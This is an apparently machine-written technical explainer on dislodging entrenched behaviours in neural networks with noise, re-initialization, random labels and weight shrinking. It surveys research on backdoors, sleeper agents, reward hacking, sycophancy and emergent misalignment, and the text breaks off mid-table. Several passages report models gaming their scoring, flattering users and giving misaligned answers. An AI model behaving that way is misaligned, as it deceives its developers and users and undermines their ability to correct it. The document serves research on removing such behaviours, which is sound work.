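# Randomization as a way to dislodge entrenched behaviors in neural networks

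## What is being dislodged, and how success is measured

To correct a neural network by randomization, researchers damage a trained network with something random and then train it again, hoping that the wanted abilities return and the unwanted behavior does not. They may add noise to the numbers inside the network, replace some of those numbers with new random values, or train the network on examples with random answers. Researchers have tried versions of this on image classifiers, on programs that play video games or steer simulated robots, and on language models. They use randomization because ordinary further training often isn't enough, and an unwanted behavior can remain even after training on a lot of new data.

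Any damage, random or not, moves a network away from its previous state. So when a random treatment works, the randomness may be the reason, or any change of the same size might have worked as well. Knowing which is true would affect how to design a better treatment.

### How a network comes to behave as it does

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and connections of varying strength link each layer to the next. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. The network's abilities come from training, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. An unwanted behavior therefore exists only as a pattern in the weights, mixed up with everything else the network can do, and an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

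Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the wanted ones and small when they are close. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Training repeats this step over many batches of examples. Where the network already gives the right answers, the slope is close to zero and the weights hardly move.

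Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining takes weeks or months, uses billions or trillions of examples, and gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is shorter training for a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

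Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can freeze them and train a small add-on. The usual add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has nearly 17 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA for it has about 131,000 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, without giving the student any of the teacher's weights.

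### Behaviors that outlast further training

An entrenched behavior is a learned behavior that survives ordinary further training not aimed at it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given behavior is entrenched. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a deliberately installed behavior that harmless fine-tuning erased without damaging the model's abilities. Removing a behavior like that provides very little evidence that a removal method is effective, because almost any training would have worked.

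The clearest example of an entrenched behavior is a backdoor, which someone trains into a model so that it appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a privileged user. In one test, the researchers trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs, 2,500 of which carried a polygon as the trigger. The classifier got 92% of ordinary images right and put 99% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, so testing it only on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor. The best-known study of backdoors in language models, *Sleeper Agents*, found that standard safety training left them in place. A replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, got mixed results, which depended on the model and even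 on the variant of gradient descent used to train the backdoor in.

Entrenched behaviors can also arise without anyone planting them. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn a bad behavior at the very start of training and never lose it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points. In a milder version of the experiment, an agent trained with nine updates per step also did badly, but a freshly initialized network trained on that agent's stored experience soon performed well. This suggests that the data in this version was good enough and that the original network had lost the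 ability to learn from it.

The behaviors that worry AI developers most are broader, more like dispositions than habits. A network can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a famous case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level, learned to run right. Reward hacking is a related but more damaging behavior, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found reward hacking rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. A prompt that stressed valid work lowered the rates by only about six percentage points. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production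 RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that openly available models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning even when the prompt told them not to. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, can come from the same kind of scoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The company's early view was that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days. Developers can do this only if they have a copy from before the problem began and can accept losing what the model has learned since.

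Researchers usually test ways of removing a bad behavior on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have that behavior. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds. One cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint pointing to a wrong option. The other, fine-tuned only on insecure computer code, gives harmful answers to a wide range of unrelated prompts, such as suggesting expired medications to a bored user. Dispositions also differ in how they respond to the same treatment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), training 108 model organisms to agree with themselves generally weakened reward hacking but strengthened sycophancy.

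### Disruption, recovery, check

Randomization methods generally have three steps. A disruption step deliberately damages the network. A recovery step then either trains it on clean data, which has examples of correct behavior and none of the unwanted behavior, or distills a well-behaved teacher into it. Finally, researchers test which behaviors have returned.

In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) generalize damage and retraining into a framework they call forget-and-relearn. A forgetting operation must meet two conditions. It must lower accuracy on the training data whenever that accuracy was above chance, since otherwise there is nothing to relearn. It must also leave the network with some information about that data (formally, positive mutual information with it), so that retraining can use it. For ordinary networks, both conditions hold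 if accuracy drops but stays above chance. The hope is that the damage is uneven. When Zhou and colleagues re-initialized a random subset of the weights in a small handwritten-digit classifier, accuracy fell further on mislabeled examples than on correctly labeled ones, although the network had learned both perfectly.

A completely random network fails the condition about remaining information. Distillation gets around this, because the teacher still has what the student has lost.

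Randomness can enter through the weights as a whole. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, damage a network with the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × N

where N is a set of random numbers of the sort that starts off a new network, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old network gives way, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1 the result is a brand-new network. Randomness can also go into selected parts: Nikishin and colleagues periodically give an agent's last layers fresh random weights and leave the earlier layers alone. Or it can go into the targets. Zhu and colleagues train a backdoored classifier on clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels, so that gradient descent itself does the damage.

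None of these is purely random. The formula above also shrinks the old weights, which involves no randomness, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone (β = 0) can be effective too.

### Why removal alone proves nothing

A claim to have removed a behavior means little without a measure of the performance that remains. Setting every weight in a language model to zero would stop it from cheating, flattering or responding to a trigger, but it would also leave the model unable to answer questions, because every possible next word would be equally likely.

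Researchers can plot *p*, the share of its original performance that a treated model keeps, against *b*, the share of its original bad behavior that remains. The untreated model is at 100% on both, and a destroyed model is at zero on both. Varying how harshly the model is treated, through the amount of noise or the length of training, gives points between these two that form a trade-off curve.

Suppose we repair nothing and instead send each question to the original model with probability *q* and otherwise to the destroyed one. Average performance *p* is then *q* × 100% + (1 − *q*) × 0% = *q*, and bad behavior *b* also averages *q*. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, this mixture traces the straight line *b* = *p*, so a method has achieved something only if it lands below that line.

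A treatment that keeps 60% of a model's performance and leaves 60% of its bad behavior is no better than sending only 60% of questions to the original model. A treatment that keeps 90% of performance and leaves 20% of the bad behavior does better than any such mixture, since a mixture that kept 90% of performance would also leave 90% of the bad behavior, and one that cut the bad behavior to 20% would keep only 20% of performance.

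The baseline needs adjusting on tests where guessing earns marks. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions. A destroyed model that guesses scores 25%, which is 31% of the original performance, so the line starts at *p* = 31% instead of zero. A mixture that keeps 60% of performance then leaves only about 42% of the bad behavior, so the 60/60 treatment is worse than the mixture.

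The choice of performance test matters even more. He et al. tried gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the bad examples, on Qwen3-4B, a small model that had been taught to cheat. Cheating fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, while accuracy on questions without a hint fell from 46.8% to 39.5%. By that measure, the treated model kept 84% of its performance with less than 1% of the cheating left, which is a very good trade-off. But on questions with a hint, it got only 0.7% right, compared with 42.9% before it was taught to cheat. It had stopped following hints because it could no longer answer almost any question that contained one.

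### Attack success rate and Fidelity

For backdoors the bad behavior has a standard measure, the attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behavior. In an image classifier, that means the share of triggered images from other classes that end up in the attacker's class. Zhu and colleagues combine it with accuracy in a single score, Fidelity:

Fidelity = (accuracy after − attack success rate after) / accuracy before

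A perfect treatment has a Fidelity of 1. Their polygon classifier, with 92% accuracy and 99% attack success, scores (92 − 99) / 92, or about −0.08, before any treatment. If a treatment brought it to 90% accuracy and 2% attack success, the score would be 0.96. A wrecked network guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time and would also put 10% of triggered images in the attacker's class, so its Fidelity would be zero. Mixing the wrecked network with the original gives a score between zero and −0.08, so the dice-rolling trick can't produce a positive score here either.

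Fidelity combines accuracy and attack success into a single number, so different outcomes can have the same score. A model with 92% accuracy and 12% attack success has a Fidelity of 0.87, and so does a model with 80% accuracy and no successful attacks. Someone guarding a building would probably choose the less accurate model. Measuring Fidelity also requires triggered inputs. An experimenter who planted the trigger has plenty, but the owner of a suspect model usually has none, and a disposition such as sycophancy may have no single trigger to test.

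Both Fidelity and the trade-off curve describe a model at one moment, usually right after treatment. He and colleagues therefore add durability to their criteria and measure the behavior again after more training, once on the data that originally caused it and once on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Lee and colleagues showed why this is necessary. They trained two networks, a small language model that knew English and Korean and a randomly initialized network, to copy the outputs of a model that had learned only English, until each was almost indistinguishable from it. In a relearning test, a short burst of training on Korean text, the network that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other.

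## Why further training can leave a behavior in place

Further training on clean data, meaning examples of correct behavior, can leave a bad behavior in place. A model that already does well on clean data learns very little from more of it, and the data may never include the situation in which the bad behavior appears. Fine-tuning can also improve a network's answers while the network still relies on the same flawed cues.

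### Correct answers barely move the weights

Image classifiers and language models both produce a score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In terms of the scores *z*, that is

loss = log(sum of e^*z* over all answers) − *z* of the right answer

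The slope of this loss for any one score works out to that answer's probability, minus 1 if the answer is the right one. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so

push on a score = target − predicted probability

where the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. This difference is the residual. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the same expression when they analyze the fine-tuning of language models.

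Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a cat a 99% probability of being a cat. The push on "cat" is 0.01, and the pushes on all the other classes add up to −0.01. If the classifier had given "cat" only 10%, the push on "cat" would have been 0.9, or 90 times as strong. If the photo is relabeled "truck", the classifier that gave "cat" 99% gets a push of almost 1 on "truck" and −0.99 on "cat".

Zhu and colleagues explain why fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor in place by treating the network's outputs as approximately linear in its weights. Under that approximation, fine-tuning changes the output on any input, with or without a trigger, in proportion to the residual on the training images. They checked this on their polygon classifier by training it for a single pass over 1,000 clean images, about four updates. They did this ten times, with random wrong labels on 100 of the images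 in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. Accuracy and attack success both fell to almost zero as the number of wrong labels increased, with attack success falling slightly faster.

This argument requires only a large residual, which need not come from random labels. Labeling every cat "truck" would produce residuals about as large as labeling each cat with a random wrong class. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of random wrong labels, so their experiment can't separate the effect of randomness from the effect of large residuals.

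The argument also has limits. An image classifier with 92% accuracy still makes mistakes, and the confident ones produce large gradients. Small gradients can add up over long training. A language model rarely gives 99% probability to a single next word, so its individual residuals are often large. They average to zero only when the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next.

### Situations the training data leaves out

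Different inputs use many of the same weights, so training on one example changes the outputs on others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how this influence builds up over training. For a small step on a training example B, the effect on some other input A is roughly

change on A ≈ learning rate × overlap of A and B × residual on B

The overlap is large when the outputs on A and B depend on the same weights in the same way. A photo with a trigger and the same photo without it overlap a lot overall, but much less in the part of the network that responds to the trigger. Training on clean photos therefore affects the backdoor only indirectly. A network with a backdoor can have the same loss on clean data as one without it, in which case that loss does not favor the network without the backdoor.

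The situation missing from further training doesn't have to be a planted trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which causes misaligned answers, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After all 10,000, the misaligned answers had almost disappeared on eight standard questions. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. GPT-4o gave no such answers before the fine-tuning.

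That remainder is small, and the chat data did reduce misalignment even under the coding prompt. Mixing the two kinds of data worked much worse. Models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In a similar test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to one bored on a road trip. A plausible explanation is that mixed data contains both behaviors and the cues that separate them. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* are a more extreme case.

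### Whether fine-tuning changes the mechanism

An image classifier can recognize a cow by its shape or by the grass behind it, and either method can be accurate on ordinary photographs. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether fine-tuning moves a network from one method to the other. The paper defines two networks as using similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input, such as a new background, leave both networks' performance unaffected.

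They also compared networks geometrically. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a point on a map, with the loss as its height. Trained networks sit at low points. To compare two of them, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the researchers measured the loss along the straight line between them:

weights at *t* = (1 − *t*) × θ₁ + *t* × θ₂, for *t* from 0 to 1

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights, and a rise in the middle is called a barrier. Shuffling the units within a layer changes the weights without changing what the network computes, so the researchers also tried matching up the two networks' units first. They conjectured that two networks that can't be linearly connected, even after matching, must use different mechanisms.

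The researchers added a small box to photographs from ten classes, and the position of the box indicated the class. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 100 passes over images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the two versions, and the network stopped relying on the box.

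A small learning rate did change the mechanism in one case, when every original training image had a box that gave away its class. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so it had to change. This fits the residual argument, because a network that fails on images without boxes gets large updates from them.

In a further test they fine-tuned on only 2,500 clean images and compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method of their own, connectivity-based fine-tuning. These are the accuracies for networks whose original training data had the box in 60% of images:

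| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but a different picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

Both networks seem to work well on clean images, but the ordinary fine-tuned network usually gives the class that the box indicates, even when the picture shows something else.

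Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the usual loss. One rewards a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, up to a set height. The other makes the network's internal representations of images with and without the box more similar. The method moves the network away from its old state deliberately, without adding noise to the weights or using random labels. When the researchers tested the method's components, they found that both terms mattered. The barrier term produced a different mechanism, but the matching term was needed to select the wanted one.

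The method needs images that contain the cue, so someone has to know what the cue is. It also worked less well with 100 classes. When the box had been in 90% of the original training images, the treated network still followed the box in 46% of cases where the picture had changed.

Lubana and colleagues used artificial cues and proved their conjecture only for a simplified case with a small network. A barrier may indicate different mechanisms, but according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee shared mechanisms. So a straight low-loss path between a network and its fine-tuned version doesn't prove that the unwanted behavior survived, and the accuracies on altered images are much better evidence.

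### A pull back toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They tested two parts of this claim.

The first is resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained the copies on each other's answers, both forward (earlier copies on later copies' answers) and backward (later copies on earlier copies' answers). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going from the second copy back to the first and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, though, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies' answers may also have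 been easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull toward pretraining.

The second reason is rebound. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better, but they declined faster in the second round and ended up worse. The initial decline was steeper in larger models, among sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), and in models with more pretraining.

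Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a program for compressing text, because better predictions allow shorter encodings. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if a little new data is added to a large training dataset and a small one, the model's compression of the small dataset worsens about *k* times as fast as its compression of the large one, where *k* is the ratio of the large dataset's size to the small one's. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, safe behavior would degrade roughly 1,000 times as fast as behavior learned in pretraining. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular power-law distribution, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually doesn't include the pretraining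 data.

Elasticity would tend to bring back a bad behavior from pretraining after fine-tuning suppresses it, but would let further training remove a backdoor added during fine-tuning. Some of these backdoors survive, so elasticity can't be the only cause of persistence.

Later work complicates this account. Huang and colleagues found that rebound happens in both directions, with a few steps of training on harmless data sharply reducing misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced. They also found that models trained on narrower sets of safe answers lost their safety faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples trigger the reversion more strongly than others. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that pretraining had made better behaved still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, which a strong pull toward pretrained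 behavior should have hindered.

Traces of a behavior can remain after a rebound, and this is the most relevant complication for removal. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior, trained them back until their scores roughly matched the original model's, and then trained them toward the behavior again. The longer the first round had been, the faster the behavior returned. The models also still gave higher probability to the first round's data than the original model did. A pull toward pretraining doesn't explain these traces by itself. Huang and colleagues' theory allows for them, but it covers only limited fine-tuning, and the team didn't directly measure the forces it proposes.

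### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also fail to learn new behavior because of loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn after long training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measures this loss as a drop in how much a model improves on new data with a fixed training budget. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

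A network can keep an old behavior and still learn new ones. A backdoored classifier, for example, might quickly learn to recognize a new kind of animal and still respond to its trigger. A network that learns slowly, meanwhile, need not have any bad behavior to remove. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other. Re-initializing units that have stopped contributing could help a network learn but leave untouched the active units that carry a backdoor. Later sections return to the primacy bias in reinforcement learning and the warm-start gap, two cases in which earlier training leads to poor learning. In the warm-start gap, a network trained first on part of its data ends up worse than one trained from scratch on all of it.

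Researchers can measure plasticity by watching how well a network learns each new task in a sequence, but this works only if the tasks are equally hard. Alternatively, they can pause training at intervals, teach a copy of the network the same held-out task each time, and discard the copy. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra took the second approach.

Researchers trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before repeating the cycle. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles. They reset the optimizer, which stores statistics about recent updates, before each language so that stale statistics couldn't explain the results.

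After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language that was never part of the cycle and is unrelated to the others in it. They recorded the area under the curve of its loss during this training. A smaller area means faster learning, and the change since the first cycle is

change in % = 100 × (area after cycle *k* / area after cycle 1 − 1)

At first, practice in other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. The area for the 314-million model fell by more than 1.5%. But eventually the area began to rise for every model. To find the turning point more precisely, the researchers added tests within the cycles, after Chinese and German as well as Russian, because all three languages gave similar head starts in Vietnamese. They then smoothed the results.

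| Parameters | Turning point, in language blocks | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

The turning point marks where further training starts to hurt, not where the model becomes unable to learn. The 27-million-parameter model reached this point at about 80 billion tokens but didn't fall below its first-cycle performance until 320 billion.

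The decline also occurred without abrupt switches between languages. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, they all eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched abruptly.

They then looked inside the models for a cause. Large weights can slow learning, and average weight size tended to grow over training. But in the 106-million model, the weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while its learning was getting worse, and in the 53-million model, they grew while its learning was still improving.

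Some models also had many dormant units, defined in this study as units with at most 1% of their layer's average activity. They made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million model and nearly 80% of one layer in the 106-million model. In the 12-million model, however, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while the model's learning kept getting worse.

The last sign was in the attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to use. Some heads became "lazy", spreading their attention almost evenly over all the earlier words, and others "collapsed", focusing on very few. Lazy heads increased before the turning point in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million model and less common in the 106-million model.

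No single sign explains the loss of plasticity, and the measurements show only correlations. Several of these changes may together leave less of the network useful for learning. The researchers suggest limiting weight growth, restarting dormant units or adding noise to the weights, but they didn't test whether any of these would have prevented the decline.

### What this implies for much larger models

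Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

where *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and *P* the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. Larger models can train for longer before they lose plasticity, but they get there after fewer tokens per parameter: about 6,000 for the smallest model tested and 1,900 for the largest.

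The formula predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare these predictions with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but found no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-parameter models at 2 trillion. Both results fit the formula, although the two studies used different training data and measured learning differently.

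Extending the formula to 70 billion parameters gives about 60 trillion tokens, but that is a guess about a model more than 200 times as large as any in the experiment. With only eight data points, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so the data don't clearly rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the delay proportional to model size.

If the formula roughly holds, a very large model can still learn well after many trillions of tokens. A bad behavior is then more likely to survive fine-tuning because the clean data trains against it only weakly, or leaves out the situations where it appears, than because the model can no longer learn. However, the experiment covered only next-word prediction, and long reinforcement learning could reduce plasticity at a different rate.

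## Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Earlier training can make later training less effective even when both use the same kind of data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on all of it. They trained a second network on all the data, starting from random weights. Both networks fitted their training photographs almost perfectly, but on photographs held back for testing, the warm-started network got 74.4% right and the second network got 78.0%.

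This difference is the warm-start gap. The extra data improved the warm-started network's accuracy from the 70.5% it had reached after the first half, but by less than it should have. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where the network trained from scratch scored 41.4% and the warm-started one scored 35.0%. There was almost no gap on photographs of house numbers. Logistic regression, a simple model with no hidden layers, had hardly any gap on any of the three datasets.

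Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update). Some warm-started networks did catch up, but they took about as long as a fresh network and forgot their earlier training in the process, ending with weights that had little correlation with their starting weights. This resembles Lubana and colleagues' finding that classifiers dropped a misleading cue only at a large learning rate, and it suggests that distance from the old weights matters. The evidence is only correlational, though, because the settings that moved the weights further also changed the training in other ways.

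The gap also depends on how well the training is tuned. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), one reviewer objected that a fixed, small learning rate could itself cause poor results. *DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) later used a learning rate that starts high and falls, along with randomly flipped and cropped photographs. The gap shrank to 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (94.7% against 94.4%) and 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 (76.0% against 74.1%).

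### Shrinking keeps the answers and lowers the confidence

Ash and Adams closed the gap with a method they call shrink-and-perturb. When new data arrives, they change every weight once and then train normally on the old and new data together:

new weights = λ × old weights + noise

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the noise is a set of small random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. In practice, the noise comes from a freshly initialized network, scaled down so that each layer gets noise of a suitable size. In one experiment where photographs arrived 1,000 at a time, a network with λ at 0.6 and the noise scaled to 0.01 matched the accuracy of one restarted from scratch each time and trained much faster. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found a similar benefit on CIFAR-100 with λ at 0.4 and less noise.

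The effect of shrinking is easiest to see in a three-layer network with no biases (constants added to a unit's input) and with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Setting λ to 0.5 halves every weight, so the first layer's output halves. The second layer then has half the input and weights half as large, so its output falls to a quarter of what it was. After the third layer, the final scores are 0.5³, or one eighth, of their original values.

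Suppose the network gave a photo of a cat a score of 8 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". After shrinking, the scores are 1 and 0. "Cat" still wins, but its probability falls from

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1) ≈ 0.9997 to e¹ / (e¹ + 1) ≈ 0.73

The push from a correct label is 1 minus that probability, so it grows from about 0.0003 to 0.27, or roughly 800 times. The slopes for the weights grow only about 200 times, because the signal also travels back through halved weights. A photo that barely changed the network before now produces sizable updates.

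In a warm-started network, new photographs produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, so the new ones dominate the training. Ash and Adams think the method works because shrinking the weights brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. The settings that balanced the gradients better also closed more of the gap.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor λ provably preserves the ranking of the answers in a ReLU network without biases, whatever its depth. A small classifier with biases lost accuracy only when λ fell below 0.6. An 18-layer network tolerated all but extreme shrinking because it rescales the signals inside its layers, which largely cancels the change.

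Shrinking the weights does not remove a behavior by itself, because the proof covers every possible input, including inputs with a trigger. If a backdoored network scores a triggered photo 8 for the attacker's class and 0 for the true one, the shrunken network scores it 1 and 0 and still picks the attacker's class, so the attack success rate doesn't change. Shrinking is also reversible, since doubling the halved weights restores the original network exactly.

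Shrink-and-perturb was designed to restore a network's ability to learn while keeping the function it had already learned. Its success at closing the warm-start gap is therefore only indirect evidence that it can remove a behavior. In a network like the one above, any removal would have to come from the noise or from the recovery step. Shrinking does leave much larger residuals on clean data for recovery training to reduce. But the network's answers on that data were mostly right before shrinking, so training could scale the old function back up, including its response to the trigger.

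### What the noise adds

Unlike shrinking, noise destroys information, and it destroys more when it is larger relative to the weights. If the weights are multiplied by λ = 0.4 and the noise has a typical size of 0.01, a weight of 0.2 shrinks to 0.08, which is still eight times the noise. A weight of 0.02 shrinks to 0.008, which is smaller than the noise, although without shrinking it would have been twice as large as the noise. Shrinking and adding noise together therefore mostly erases small weights, so a behavior that depends on large weights could remain largely intact.

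Ash and Adams also tried noise without shrinking, again on CIFAR-10 but with plain gradient descent, which gave lower accuracy overall:

| Starting point | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, no noise | 50.8% | 13.6 minutes |
| Old weights, noise of 0.0001 | 52.9% | 16.5 minutes |
| Old weights, noise of 0.001 | 53.5% | 38.0 minutes |
| Old weights, noise of 0.01 | 54.4% | 165.3 minutes |
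| Fresh random weights | 55.2% | 34.0 minutes |

Noise alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, but at the highest noise level the network took almost five times as long to train as a fresh one. Ash and Adams attribute the slowdown to the noise damaging the learned function. Adding noise after shrinking the weights improved accuracy and also made training faster.

Too much noise can make the method worse than starting with a fresh network. With λ at 0.3, Shin and colleagues got 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01, but 59% with noise of 0.1. A fresh network in their setup reached 67%.

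Lower confidence isn't enough to close the gap either. Ash and Adams shrank and perturbed only the last layer, which also makes the network less sure of its answers, but the network did no better than with an ordinary warm start. A standard penalty on large weights during training also failed to close the gap. The change had to reach the whole network at once, but these experiments don't explain why, and several of the NeurIPS reviewers complained about that.

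### DASH: shrinking without randomness

Shin and colleagues offer one. They blame memorized noise, meaning irrelevant detail in the training data, not random numbers added to weights. In their account, a photograph contains features that many photographs of the same class share, such as a cat's face, and details of its own, such as a particular patch of grass. A network can fit the photograph by learning the features or by memorizing the details.

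They turn this into a simple model of learning. The network repeatedly learns the most common feature among the photographs it doesn't yet fit. When no remaining feature is common enough, it memorizes whatever is left.

Suppose the threshold for learning a feature is 50 unfitted photographs, and each new batch of data has 30 that share a certain ear shape. A warm-started network memorizes the first 30, so they no longer count toward the threshold when the next 30 arrive. It memorizes those too, and never learns the ear shape however many batches follow. A fresh network trained on the first two batches together has 60 unfitted photographs and learns the ear shape.

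Shin and colleagues prove that, under these rules and with the same mix of features in every batch, a warm-started network is never more accurate than a fresh one and eventually becomes less accurate. A network that could forget the memorized details but keep the features would match the fresh one's accuracy in less time. The proof concerns an idealized learner that works in discrete steps, not gradient descent, but real classifiers behaved similarly. Stopping their first round of training before about 50% training accuracy avoided the later harm.

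Their method, DASH (direction-aware shrinking), tries to approximate that ideal. For each unit, it compares the list of incoming weights with the direction in which the training data would now push them. The measure is cosine similarity *s*, which is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Then

new weights = old weights × max(λ, *s*)

With λ at 0.05, weights with a similarity of 0.8 keep 80% of their size, and weights with a similarity of −0.3 keep 5%. The idea is that the data keeps supporting shared features but not memorized details.

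Shin and colleagues tested DASH on an 18-layer network that received its training data in 50 installments and trained to 99.9% training accuracy after each. These are the final test accuracies:

| Data | Fresh start | Warm start | Shrink-and-perturb | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
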